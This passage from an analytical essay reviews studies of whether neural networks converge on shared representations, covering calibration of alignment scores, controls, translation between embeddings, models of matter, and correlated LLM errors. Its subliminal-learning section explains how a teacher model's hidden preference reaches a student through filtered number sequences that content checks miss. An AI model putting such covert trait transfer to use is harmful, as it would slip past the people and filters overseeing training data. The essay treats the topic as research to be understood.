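4. If the real score *s* is above the threshold *t*, report (*s* − *t*)/(1 − *t*). Otherwise report zero.

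With a threshold of 0.4, for example, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.17. Choosing the best pair of layers inflates the score, so correcting each pair separately beforehand would not be enough.

The team applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85, but the models did not agree on distances, even among close neighbours. Comparisons of video with text gave a similar result.

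Gröger and colleagues present this as a refinement of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which implies agreement about neighbours but claims more. Landau and Keren are more sceptical, concluding that the apparent alignment may partly reflect a growing number of chance correlations. That seems right for the trend in CKA, but it doesn't explain the agreement about neighbours, which survived a correction designed to remove such correlations.

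### From a thousand captions to fifteen million

This surviving agreement may not be local. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is about 1% of the collection. In a small collection, a vision model and a language model may both place a lorry nearest to a sports car only because there are no other cars.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, therefore added more candidates. Their team includes Alexei Efros, who had already criticised the Wikipedia data. With 1,024 candidates, the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA had agreement scores of 0.135 using ten nearest neighbours and 0.058 using one. With 15 million pictures and captions from the web, the scores fell to 0.008 and 0.001.

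Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 as the collections grew, so the fall is not inevitable in large collections. This helps with the question that Huh and colleagues left open, since two networks that receive the same type of data can agree far better than 0.16. Agreement between vision and language models also remained stable when the number of neighbours stayed at 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but not finer distinctions. If a photograph shows a particular model of car from the side, the vision model may find another car seen from the side, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car.

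A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times what chance would give with 15 million candidates. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so a large multiple of a tiny chance score is no sign of convergence. Their argument is right about whether the representations are the same, but the multiple still matters for whether the networks are connected at all. It may overstate the connection, though, because most of the matches they show from the larger collections are near-duplicates that their clean-up missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

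The tendency of better language models to align more closely with vision models also depends on how detailed the comparison is. In a collection of a million items, the trend was not noticeable when the researchers counted each item's ten nearest neighbours, but it returned when they counted the nearest 1%.

Koepke and colleagues then returned to the original 1,024 items and tested 55 language models, including many too recent for the first study. On tests of science, arithmetic, general knowledge and logic, the alignment of the recent models levelled off. Extending the earlier trend line predicted their alignment less accurately than using their average. The trend partly continued on a test of common sense and on predicting Wikipedia text. The levelling-off appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2, though the team leaves open what would happen if vision and language models improved together.

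Another difficulty is that one picture can have many good captions and one caption can suit many pictures. Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with 11 generated captions for each real picture and 12 generated pictures for each prompt. Scores fell as they added more captions or pictures on one side, because a picture's nearest neighbour was then often another picture for the same prompt, while the prompt's nearest neighbour had to be a different prompt. They acknowledge that this is mainly a fault in the measure, and a version that adjusts for the density of each collection remained stable.

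### Missing information or different organisation

Koepke and colleagues tested whether vision and language models differ only because captions leave out some of what images show. If so, longer captions should close the gap. They used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into a thousand categories, with generated captions of up to 500 words. Agreement improved with caption length at first, but stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words.

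Agreement among vision models served as the measure of how much agreement was possible. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) ranks all pairs of items by distance in each network and correlates the two rankings. On RSA, vision models from different families reached about 0.82, and models from the same family about 0.95. Agreement between vision and language was only 51–58% as high as agreement between vision models on RSA, but 83–92% as high on centered kernel alignment (CKA), which gives most weight to the broadest differences between items.

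The researchers also reduced each representation to its few strongest directions of variation. Agreement between vision and language networks peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 as they added the others back. Networks of the same type share those other directions, so they are not noise.

Similarly, someone who thinks of a town in terms of bus routes would not come to organise it like someone who thinks in terms of rent just by learning more facts about it. Koepke and colleagues, like Bosch and colleagues, describe the models as having different, partly overlapping umwelten.

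But their division into shared categories and unshared details may be too sharp. Within a single ImageNet category, the RSA agreement between vision and language models was 77–85% as high as between vision models. For the arrangement of the categories themselves, it was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 between the least similar pair of vision models. By this measure, vision and language models agree about as well within categories as they do on how the categories are arranged. The low figure of 51–58% appears only when all pairs of pictures are ranked together.

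All this is compatible with a common world that vision and language models divide up differently. It is harder to reconcile with the stronger idea that the type of data will stop mattering once models are good enough.

### Who is near whom, and how near

Neighbour overlap compares only nearby items and ignores exact distances, while CKA compares all items and uses their similarity values. When the trend in one measure survives correction and the trend in the other doesn't, either difference could be responsible. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues tried to separate the two.

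You et al. needed a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores distances, so they used minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree connects every item using the least possible total length of links, like the shortest set of roads connecting 1,024 towns, which has exactly 1,023 roads. They built a tree for the items in each network and counted the fraction of links that two networks had in common. After correction by shuffling, all 204 pairs of vision and language models agreed more than chance would explain, and larger models generally agreed more.

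They conclude that agreement about which items are related extends to the global level. But the tree also reflects local structure, because it always contains the link between each item and its nearest neighbour. One link can do this for at most two items, so at least 512 of the 1,023 links join an item to its nearest neighbour. This may partly explain why the tree scores and the ordinary neighbour scores ranked the model pairs almost identically, with a correlation of 0.968. The study also used the same 1,024 Wikipedia items, so it doesn't address the objection that they are too sparse.

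To include distances again, You and colleagues gave each shared link less weight the more its relative length differed between the two networks. A parameter controls how sharply the weight falls. The second column below shows the weight of a link whose two relative lengths differ by 10%.

| Strictness | Weight of a link with a 10% difference | Neighbour score kept | Tree score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
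| loose (1) | 0.91 | 86% | 83% |
| medium (0.1) | 0.39 | 39% | 35% |
| strict (0.01) | almost 0 | 6% | 6% |

Some of this decline is built into the measure, since any disagreement lowers the score more under a stricter rule. The advantage of larger models also shrank as the rule became stricter, for both neighbours and trees, and this result is more informative. The team found the same pattern with another distance measure and with video.

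If the world produces the agreement, the idealised derivation by Huh and colleagues predicts that different networks' similarity values will match, apart from a constant. Real networks seem to agree much more on which items are closer together than on how close they are. This doesn't refute the shared-reality account, because the derivation's assumptions fail for real photographs and captions, but the evidence supports a looser version than the one derived.

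### Translation without a dictionary

Networks that work with the same type of data can agree closely enough for someone to translate between them without examples of correct translations. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, showed this for text embedding models, which turn a passage into a list of numbers so that a computer can search by meaning. They trained a translator, vec2vec, to turn one model's lists into another's, using the first model's lists for a million passages and the second model's lists for a different million.

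Since no passage appeared in both sets, the translator could not learn from matched pairs. It had to satisfy other requirements.

- A second network, trained to spot fakes, should be unable to tell translated lists from genuine ones.
- Translating a list into the other model's format and back should return the original list.
- Passages that were similar before translation should be equally similar afterwards.

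This can work for the same reason that someone can line up two unlabelled maps of one country by matching their coastlines. It would fail if the two models arranged passages in quite different shapes.

In the main test, the translator converted one model's list for a passage, and the researchers checked whether the closest of 8,192 lists from the other model belonged to the same passage. For models built on different underlying networks, the closest list was the right one 82–100% of the time. Without translation, the lists almost never matched. Training was unstable, and the team reports the best of several attempts, but luck can't explain these results because a random guess would be right only once in 8,192 tries.

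Three of the models were built on the same network, BERT, and their untranslated lists picked out the right passage at least 99% of the time. Their common origin is enough to explain the match, so they do not count as further cases of convergence.

The researchers trained the translator on web searches and Wikipedia answers. It also worked well on tweets for most pairs of models, but did much worse on medical records. For most pairs with different underlying networks, it found the right record between 1% and 60% of the time. The models may organise medical text differently, or the translator may have been trained on too little of it.

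Jha and colleagues limit their conjecture to networks with the same training objective and type of data. Within those limits it is impressive, and both of the ordinary accounts can explain it. All the models had learned from human writing to place passages with similar meanings close together. A common language and task might give these arrangements the same shape even if the passages were all fiction.

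### Models of matter

Captions and photographs reflect what people find interesting, but the forces between atoms don't depend on what people write about them. Models that predict how atoms behave therefore offer a better chance of finding agreement that comes from the world.

Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models, including protein models and general-purpose language models. Some of the models take a molecule as input in the form of a string of characters, and others take the three-dimensional positions of its atoms. These two kinds of model had clearly related representations, which agreed more than those of vision and language models had in earlier work. The researchers explain that, for the small molecules they tested, the string contains most of the information that the positions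 do.

They also found that the more accurately a model predicted the energies of materials, the more its representations resembled those of the best model. This is the kind of result that would best support the shared-reality account, because it ties agreement to success in predicting something outside the networks.

Shared training data could produce some of the same trend. The best model and many of the others were trained on OMat24, the materials dataset that supplied the test. A model trained on OMat24 will tend to make smaller errors on it, and may resemble the best model because they share data. Edamadaka and colleagues found that models trained on the same dataset resembled each other more than models of the same design trained on different datasets. However, they also report that alignment rose with size and accuracy within families of models trained on the same data, which shared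 data alone does not explain.

Accuracy on a task doesn't guarantee agreement. MACE-OFF, which was trained on a different dataset, predicted the energies of small molecules well but was only weakly aligned with the other good models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that its solution works only for a narrow range of molecules, and it did do worse than its main rival on a broader test.

The models could also agree while they were wrong. When the researchers tested them on large molecules unlike anything in most of the training data, nearly all the models did badly, yet their representations contained almost the same incomplete information. The representations now grouped by model design instead of by dataset. Anyone who saw only the high agreement might have concluded that the models understood these molecules.

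The energies came from density functional theory, a standard way of approximating quantum mechanics on a computer, so even the successful predictions are not direct tests against nature. Models that learn from the theory will also share its errors, just as two networks trained on images from the same camera can share its quirks.

Imperial College London describes a study of seven atomic models in which Zhenzhu Li and Aron Walsh reached a similar conclusion. To compare the models, they described each atom's surroundings by their relation to a fixed set of reference cases, called anchors. In this common format, all seven models reproduced the pattern of the periodic table. The anchors are the same for every model, so the format itself may make some of the descriptions look more alike.

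*From Plato to Aristotle* points out that the two studies disagree about particular models. Edamadaka and colleagues found strong alignment between MACE models and some versions of Orb-v3. Li and Walsh found almost no overlap between an atom's neighbours in Orb-v3 and in MACE. Both findings could be correct, because the first study averaged over all the atoms in a structure and the second looked at single atoms. *From Plato to Aristotle* recommends repeating both comparisons on the same samples and using calibrated scores to recompute the trend between alignment and accuracy.

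### What the scores leave uncontrolled

A calibrated score rules out chance, but it doesn't show what causes the remaining agreement. Shuffling the captions removes the agreement, which shows only that the networks respond to something a picture and its caption have in common. For a captioned picture of a wolf, that could be the animal itself or the habits of people who photograph and describe wolves.

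The channel version of the shared-mind account also predicts agreement above the baseline, so these scores are consistent with it. But they give it little support, because a shared world and a shared origin already make such agreement likely.

The pattern of agreement may be more informative than its level. Agreement is much stronger between networks that receive the same type of data, and among models of matter it follows the training dataset. This makes a strong channel less plausible, because a medium that passed content freely between minds should produce as much agreement between a network trained on pictures and one trained on text as between two trained on the same type of data. But the channel could be faint, or work best between similar systems, and its predictions would then be hard to distinguish from those of a shared origin.

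These measurements were made after training, which limits what they could reveal about a channel. A trained network is a file of fixed numbers, and running it twice on the same picture gives the same list, apart from tiny rounding differences. Researchers can therefore compute one network's lists months after the other's. A channel between two running networks would play no part in such a comparison, so any influence on the scores would have to date from training. The studies mostly used models that other people had trained earlier, with overlapping data and similar methods, and nobody had tried to isolate the networks from one another.

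Better scores of this kind would not help test the mental-source and single-subject versions, because neither predicts anything distinctive about the scores. A useful test of the channel version would compare networks that differ in data, design and human selection, and would include some content that only one of them has had a chance to learn.

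## Experiments that change what the systems share

To find out which of the things networks share makes their representations match, researchers can train the networks themselves, changing one factor while keeping the others fixed, and see whether the agreement changes. Comparing finished networks alone can't show which factor is responsible.

Suppose a survey finds that pairs of networks trained on the same photographs agree more than pairs trained on different ones. The shared photographs may be the reason, but so may shared design, because laboratories that use the same photographs may also favour the same design. If an experimenter instead assigns the photographs to networks at random, design is no longer correlated with data, and a difference that persists over many pairs must come from the photographs.

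Most such experiments use small networks. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) describes completely independent training data as unattainable for today's large models, because families such as Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo draw on overlapping collections of web pages, code and books. Experimenters can choose everything a small network learns from, but the results may not hold for large ones.

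### Taking away the training

An untrained network has a design and random starting weights (the numbers that training adjusts), but it has learned nothing. If two untrained networks agree, the reason can't be that both have learned a model of the world.

*Convergence Without Understanding* ran this control on 14 language models, using 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Its untrained models scored 0.864 on CKA, and its trained models scored 0.612. Nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher for the untrained models, at 0.592 against 0.435. The paper concludes that training drives the models apart from a similar starting point, as each develops its own specialised computations.

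Some of the CKA score may be due to chance, because these networks are wide. But chance doesn't explain the untrained models' neighbour overlap of 0.592. The study counted five neighbours among 800 problems, so chance would give an overlap of only about 0.006.

Two networks may agree because of the inputs used to test them. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, point out that two photographs with similar pixels tend to stay similar in the early layers of any network, even a random one. Two random networks can therefore agree because both inherit similarities already in the photographs. In a small demonstration with 20 images, Cui and colleagues scrambled the weights of an image network twice, using different random noise each time. The first layers of the two scrambled networks had a CKA similarity of 0.99, higher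 than the 0.95 between a trained network and a version of it with further training.

The team then computed a table of similarities directly from the pixels and removed from each network's table whatever the pixel table could predict. The scrambled pair's score dropped to 0.43 and the trained pair's to 0.72, with the trained pair higher, as expected. The correction worked best in early layers. In deeper layers, even the corrected score could not distinguish trained pairs from random ones.

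Something similar may have happened with the 800 problems. They came from four collections, and problems from the same collection tend to have similar length and wording. Untrained language models could agree by grouping problems by these features. *Convergence Without Understanding* mentions that input statistics can inflate scores but does not correct the scores it reports.

Trained networks may also score too low. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) repeated the control on one pair of language models, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, and got opposite results from different measures.

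| Measure (middle layers) | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| nearest-neighbour overlap | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |

He attributes this to a few positions in a trained network's lists that take enormous values and dominate CKA but affect neighbour overlap less. His study is very small, with 24 pairs of words or concepts, and AI agents wrote and ran its code. His explanation also can't account for the larger study, where neighbour overlap was higher for the untrained models too. The two studies used different models and inputs and extracted the lists differently, so it is unclear how general the larger study's result is.

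Subtracting the untrained networks' agreement score from the trained networks' score doesn't isolate what training taught them, because the two groups may agree about different things. Suppose the test items are a short and a long sentence about dogs, and a short and a long sentence about tax. Two untrained networks might both pair the sentences by length, and two trained ones might both pair them by topic. Agreement would be perfect in both cases, so the difference would be zero even though training had changed how the networks group the sentences.

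A better check is whether untrained networks share the structure common to trained ones. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, broke the similarities in each of 162 vision models into 50 dimensions, such as one that is high for pictures of animals, and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other models. Untrained networks scored near the bottom. The most widely shared dimensions were also the easiest to interpret. People could find no common theme in 4% of them, compared with 78% of the least shared. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* also reports near-zero similarity between untrained networks on its own measure.

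The control therefore shows that a common design and common test inputs can produce a high score without any learning, but not that they produce trained networks' agreement about animals or food. The contribution of the inputs is also hard to classify because it comes partly from the world, since photographs of dogs and wolves look alike because the animals do.

### Varying the data and the task

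In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small networks and controlled how much the two had in common. In one series, each pair had the same design and learned the same task from equally large datasets, but shared anywhere from none to all of their training examples. The more examples they shared, the higher their CKA, both for image classifiers and for small language models. The trend also held on test data from a different source. The autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and then reconstruct it, showed a few exceptions.

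This is direct evidence for one part of the shared-origin account. But even the pairs with no examples in common were far from independent, since both networks' examples came from the same collection of photographs or texts. The experiment therefore measures how much sharing individual examples adds to the agreement between networks that already share a source.

The team then kept the data identical and changed the task. They made 800,000 pictures, each combining a coloured shape with a digit. In the condition with the least overlap, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. In an intermediate condition, each learned two attributes, one of which they had in common. In the condition with the most overlap, both learned colour, shape and digit. CKA rose as the tasks overlapped more, although both networks saw the same pictures throughout. Systems that observe the same things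 can thus represent them differently if their tasks differ, much as Bosch and colleagues would expect.

However, the number of categories also rose, from 8 or 10 in the first condition to 800 in the last. A network must use every attribute to distinguish 800 combinations, so the extra detail might have raised agreement by itself. Training two networks on shapes alone would help separate the two explanations, because they would have identical tasks but only eight categories.

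Li, Vu and colleagues compare the factors using mutual information, which measures how much one can learn about the score from knowing the overlap. They report 0.360 for data, 0.566 for task and 0.747 when both increased together. These figures don't show that task matters more than data, because mutual information measures how reliably two things vary together, not how much one changes the other. The task figure also comes from a single image dataset and a single design, whereas the data figure is an average over several. When data and task overlap increased together, the trend reversed for two of the image collections on familiar kinds of pictures.

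It is hard to vary overlap in text without also varying how much text a network learns from. *Double Trouble* (2026) addresses this in bilingual language models by replacing the English documents that two models share with separate sets, while still giving each model 1,500 training steps of English. The replacement changed the models' disagreement about neighbours by similar amounts whether the study's translations were good or poor, so differences in translation quality are unlikely to explain the results.

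### Varying the ancestry

Common ancestry can produce agreement that looks much more like the effect of a hidden medium. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model could pick up another model's preferences from data unrelated to those preferences, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

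1. The experimenter instructs a "teacher" model to love cats, and then asks it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. A filter discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A "student" model trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without ever receiving the instruction about cats.
4. The experimenter asks the student to name its favourite animal. It says "cat" more often than before.

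A reader would find no reference to cats in the numbers. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect generally disappeared if the teacher and the student came from different base models, meaning that they started from different weights.

A toy network with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows why this matters. Its preference for cats is *a*, and its tendency to write the digit 7 is *a* + *b*. Suppose both weights start at 1. Raising the teacher's *a* to 1.4 strengthens its preference for cats, but also raises its tendency to write 7 from 2 to 2.4. The student then trains until its tendency to write 7 is also 2.4. Ordinary training raises both weights equally here, because each has the same effect on that tendency.

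| | *a*, *b* at the start | *a*, *b* afterwards | Liking for cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| teacher | 1, 1 | 1.4, 1 | rises from 1 to 1.4 |
| student with the same start | 1, 1 | 1.2, 1.2 | rises from 1 to 1.2 |
| student with a different start | 2, 1 | 1.7, 0.7 | falls from 2 to 1.7 |

The teacher and both students end up writing 7 equally often, at a frequency of 2.4. This is an increase for the student that started where the teacher did, and the training that produces it also makes that student like cats more. The other student wrote 7 more often than this before training, so the same data lowers its frequency and makes it like cats less. The data's effect on a student's preference therefore depends on where that student started.

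The reasoning extends to networks with billions of weights. Let δ be the small change in weights that turned the starting network into the teacher, and let J be the matrix of each output's rate of change with respect to each weight. The teacher's outputs differ from the starting network's by about Jδ. A student with the same start that takes one small training step towards those outputs changes its weights in the direction JᵀJδ. The inner product of that direction with δ is the squared length of Jδ, which can't be negative. So the student moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the outputs are about. If δ was a small training step towards liking cats, the student's step will also increase its liking for cats, or leave it unchanged, provided both steps are small enough. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind. If the student starts from different weights,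 δ is no longer the difference between student and teacher, and the argument fails.

The argument guarantees the direction of the effect but not that it will be noticeable, and it doesn't strictly cover a teacher that has only received an instruction, since its weights haven't changed. In practice, the effect is fragile. Experimenters often train a student with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds a small adjustment whose "rank" limits how complex it can be. Nief and colleagues found that preferences transferred best at intermediate ranks. In one model, the best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. A preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank, and Llama 3.1 showed no effect at all. The effect also didn't appear when they trained all the weights. They suggest that at some ranks, the student finds a way to imitate the digits that is tied to the preference. The toy network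 has a similar weakness, because a student could also match the teacher's 7s by raising *b* alone.

The wording around the numbers also mattered. One student named wolves 8.9% of the time before training. After training with a standard introduction that told the model it was Qwen, it named wolves 50.4% of the time when tested with the same introduction and about 13% when tested without it. When Nief and colleagues switched off the LoRA adjustment only where the model processed the word "Qwen", little of the preference remained.

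These details suggest that the effect involves ordinary computation and not a hidden medium. Nief and colleagues describe an experiment by Schrodi and colleagues that suggests the same. Schrodi's team identified the places in the number sequences where the teacher and the student would predict different continuations. When the student's training skipped those places, the effect vanished. If a hidden medium connected the two models directly, leaving a few digits out of the training should not have stopped the effect.

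The student may even acquire traits the teacher didn't have. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that training on one trait can also strengthen others, and that the traits fall into clusters. This is easy to understand if traits share weights inside the network, as cats and 7s do in the toy example. It would be harder to explain if the training data carried the specific content "loves cats".

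Subliminal learning therefore means that checking the meaning of the text that passed between two models is not enough to rule out that text as a channel. If the models share an arbitrary preference that the text never expresses, an observer might wrongly conclude that the preference travelled by some other route. The observer would also need to know whether the models started from the same weights and whether either had learned from the other's outputs.

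Researchers can also connect models directly, but similar representations don't reliably let one model influence another, even with a translator between them. Cárdenas Piepereit trained small translators to convert one language model's internal state into another's. For three pairs of models, the translators picked out the right state from 20 candidates 45–50% of the time. He then inserted translated states into the second model while it was writing. In one pair, the resulting text matched the original question in 7 of 30 trials, and in none when he inserted an unrelated state. In the other two pairs, the text never matched.

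### Varying the world

In a game or a simulation, the experimenter knows the true state of the world and can change it, and so can check a network's representations against the world as well as against other networks. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), for example, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model never saw a board, but the researchers could work out from its internal activity which squares were occupied and by which colour. Its representations therefore contained more than information about which moves tend to follow one another.

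Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, asked whether networks that learn to predict the same simulated world become more alike. They used five simulations, including a maze, a block to push, a rope and a heap of loose particles. In each system, a pretrained, frozen vision network turned each frame into numbers, and a predictor learned to forecast the next frame's numbers from the earlier frames and the actions taken. The predictors all had the same basic design, but the vision networks had learned in very different ways: DINOv2 from pictures alone, SigLIP from pictures with text, and MAE by filling in hidden parts of pictures. The study also included a ResNet, an older design, for comparison.

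In most of the simulations, the predictors that used SigLIP and MAE became more similar to a reference predictor based on DINOv2 as training went on. The ResNet-based predictor remained the least similar, but in one maze it reached the goal 76% of the time, slightly more often than one of the DINOv2-based systems. Systems can apparently predict a world well without representing it in the same way.

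The frozen vision networks already agreed to some extent, so the predictors might have passed that agreement on. To test this, the team measured agreement before the predictor, after one round of training and after ten. It usually fell after one round and then often rose again, especially for the systems without a ResNet. The predictors generally did not return to their own vision networks' arrangement, so the later rise seems to come from learning to predict. At later checkpoints, up to about 50 rounds, agreement rose, fell or levelled off depending on the system and the simulation.

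The team also joined the first half of one predictor to the second half of another, with small trained adapters between them. In the maze, a predictor made from DINOv2 and SigLIP halves succeeded 90% of the time. In a harder task with a wall, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 90% and 86% for the original systems. When the first half came from MAE, success in the wall task dropped to 2% or less. Because the adapters can contribute to success, even the good results show only that the halves were compatible, not that they were identical.

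Li, Ma and colleagues never compared networks from different simulations, which is the main limit of their work for this question. All the networks they compared had the same world, the same prediction task and nearly the same predictor, and any of these could have made the networks similar. To find out how much the world contributes, someone would have to change it for one network and not for the other.

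### Crossing world with design

The experiment still needed would vary both world and design. The experimenter would train many pairs of networks, covering every combination of same or different simulated world and same or different design. Here are invented average scores, corrected so that 0 means chance.

| | Same design | Different design |
|---|---|---|
| Same world | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Different worlds | 0.20 | 0.10 |

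Sharing a world adds 0.40, whether the designs match (0.60 − 0.20) or differ (0.50 − 0.10). Sharing a design adds 0.10, whether the worlds match (0.60 − 0.50) or differ (0.20 − 0.10). On these figures, the world would matter four times as much as the design.

The effects of world and design might not simply add. If the score for the same world and different designs were 0.25 instead of 0.50, sharing a world would add 0.40 for networks of the same design but only 0.15 for networks of different designs. A shared world would then produce strong agreement mainly among networks built to represent it in similar ways, as the persistent gap between ResNet and the other systems might suggest.

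Networks in the same world would need to learn from separate recordings, so that sharing a world doesn't also mean sharing data. Each network should start from its own random weights, so that no two descend from the same network. The networks' tasks should be equally demanding. The experimenter should also train enough pairs to measure how much scores vary by chance, since a design effect of 0.10 means little if repeating the experiment could change it by that much. Li, Vu and colleagues used ten random seeds for each of their image conditions.

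Comparing networks trained in different worlds also requires test inputs that could come from either world. One solution is to make the worlds look the same but follow different rules. In one world, colour might determine how an object moves, so that red balls and red cubes bounce while blue ones stick. In the other, shape might determine it, so that all balls bounce and all cubes stick. The experimenter could then show both networks the same still pictures. The first network should represent a red ball as similar to a red cube, and the second should represent it as similar to a blue ball.

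The remaining 0.10 in the last cell would show that the networks still had something in common. Using the same test pictures for both networks could explain some of it, since *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that similarity depends on the test data as well as on the models. The worlds may also share features, such as objects that persist over time, and the training method may favour some arrangements over others.

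Experiments on speech show how easily such a residue arises. *Lost but not erased* (2026) trained speech networks on one language and then another to see whether they kept traces of the first. For a lower limit, it compared pairs of networks trained on different languages with no shared data. It notes that even these networks can be somewhat alike, because some speech sounds are very similar across languages.

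The remaining agreement would therefore not by itself be evidence of a shared mind. The experimenter could try to reduce it by training the networks with different methods or on worlds with less in common. If it persisted through every such change, the experimenter would have reason to test directly for a channel between the networks, using content that neither could have learned.

However, a channel that added the same amount of agreement to every pair could account for at most the residue of 0.10 in each cell, and the effect of the world would still be 0.40. This limit would not apply to a channel that worked best between similar networks. The mental-source version again predicts the same four numbers as the shared-reality account.

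## Agreement among deployed language models

Outside researchers can't run that kind of experiment on commercial chatbots. Companies rarely disclose their models' exact training data, and retraining a large model with one factor changed would be very expensive. Researchers can only ask finished models the same questions and compare the answers, but these are the systems that have led some people to say that all AI is one mind.

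### When two models are both wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures shared mistakes mainly on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford University. The percentages below cover only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
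| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, if models guessed at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42.3% | 60% |
| Pairs that matched more often than random guessing would | 100% | 97.5% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models from the same developer matched 6.6 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs, and two models with the same basic design matched 7.6 points more often. Accuracy made a larger difference on Helm, where the paper's estimates imply that two models of average accuracy from different developers match about 60% of the time, and two models one standard deviation above average match about 74% of the time.

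Random guessing is a poor baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, as in the bat-and-ball puzzle. Suppose one of three wrong answers attracts 75% of those who err, and the other two attract 12.5% each. Two unconnected test-takers would then choose the same wrong answer 59% of the time when both err. The 60% average on Helm could therefore come mostly from the questions. The wrong answers that people choose on the same questions would make a better baseline.

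The effect of accuracy may also be partly an artifact of mistakes in the answer key. A model that knows every answer will be marked wrong on exactly the questions where the key is mistaken, and two such models will always give the same "wrong" answer. As models improve, these faulty questions make up a larger share of their recorded errors, which makes those errors more alike. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. Each question had nine wrong answers, so if the models had guessed, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 of them did. The key could be wrong on these seven questions, so it should be checked before the agreement is treated as shared error.

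Questions with tempting wrong answers can't explain how closely one pair of models on Helm agreed. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and gave different wrong answers on only about four of those. The paper identifies no publicly stated direct relationship between the two. The obvious guesses are that one model derives from the other or that somebody mixed up the leaderboard's records, and the companies could settle the matter. To explain this agreement, a non-physical medium would have to connect these two models almost perfectly while leaving most other pairs to disagree on about 40% of the questions they both got wrong.

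The correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between forecasting errors in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* need a baseline too. The paper defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Both models' errors include the same outcome, so the errors will be correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose that half the events happen and two forecasters independently pick random numbers between 0 and 1. The outcome contributes a variance of 1/4 to each error and the random number contributes 1/12, so the correlation is (1/4) ÷ (1/4 + 1/12), or 0.75, which is about as high as the correlations between the commercial models. The reported correlations are therefore weak evidence that the models have a common origin, and even weaker evidence that they share a mind.

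### Time as a river

Requests with no correct answer should be more revealing, since they leave more room for arbitrary choices. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 such requests to more than 70 language models and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. For the 25 models they describe in most detail, answers from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, on a scale where 1 means the same. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models gave an identical motto for a self-help page, but both were Qwen models from Alibaba.

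Schaeffer and colleagues estimated what these scores would be if the models had different ideas. They used pairs of answers that took different approaches to the same request, such as one that compared time to a river and one that compared it to a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was between 0.70 and 0.72, so a score of 0.71 is almost no evidence about whether two models had the same idea. This baseline doesn't account for all the similarity in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, where 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas. But both answers in each of that test's pairs came from the same model, so the difference shows that models repeat themselves, not that they agree with one another.

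The metaphors are better evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from 43 other models, which Jiang and colleagues had tested. Time was an unusually favourable example, however, because answers about it were among the least varied for the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

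People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the comparison appears often in the human writing that models learn from. It is hard to find out whether models use it more than people do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three requests online, but suspected that chatbots had written most of the answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* cites Wenger and Kenett (2025) as finding that language models' answers on other creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do.

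Models could vary less in their answers than the people they learned from, without any contact between the models, if training amplifies a modest preference in their shared material. Suppose 30% of people would choose a river and no other comparison would attract more than 10%. If every company trains its model to prefer the sort of answer that most people like, every model may choose the river nearly every time. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open, but their candidates include the original training text, later training on human preferences, and text from one model that ends up in another's training data.

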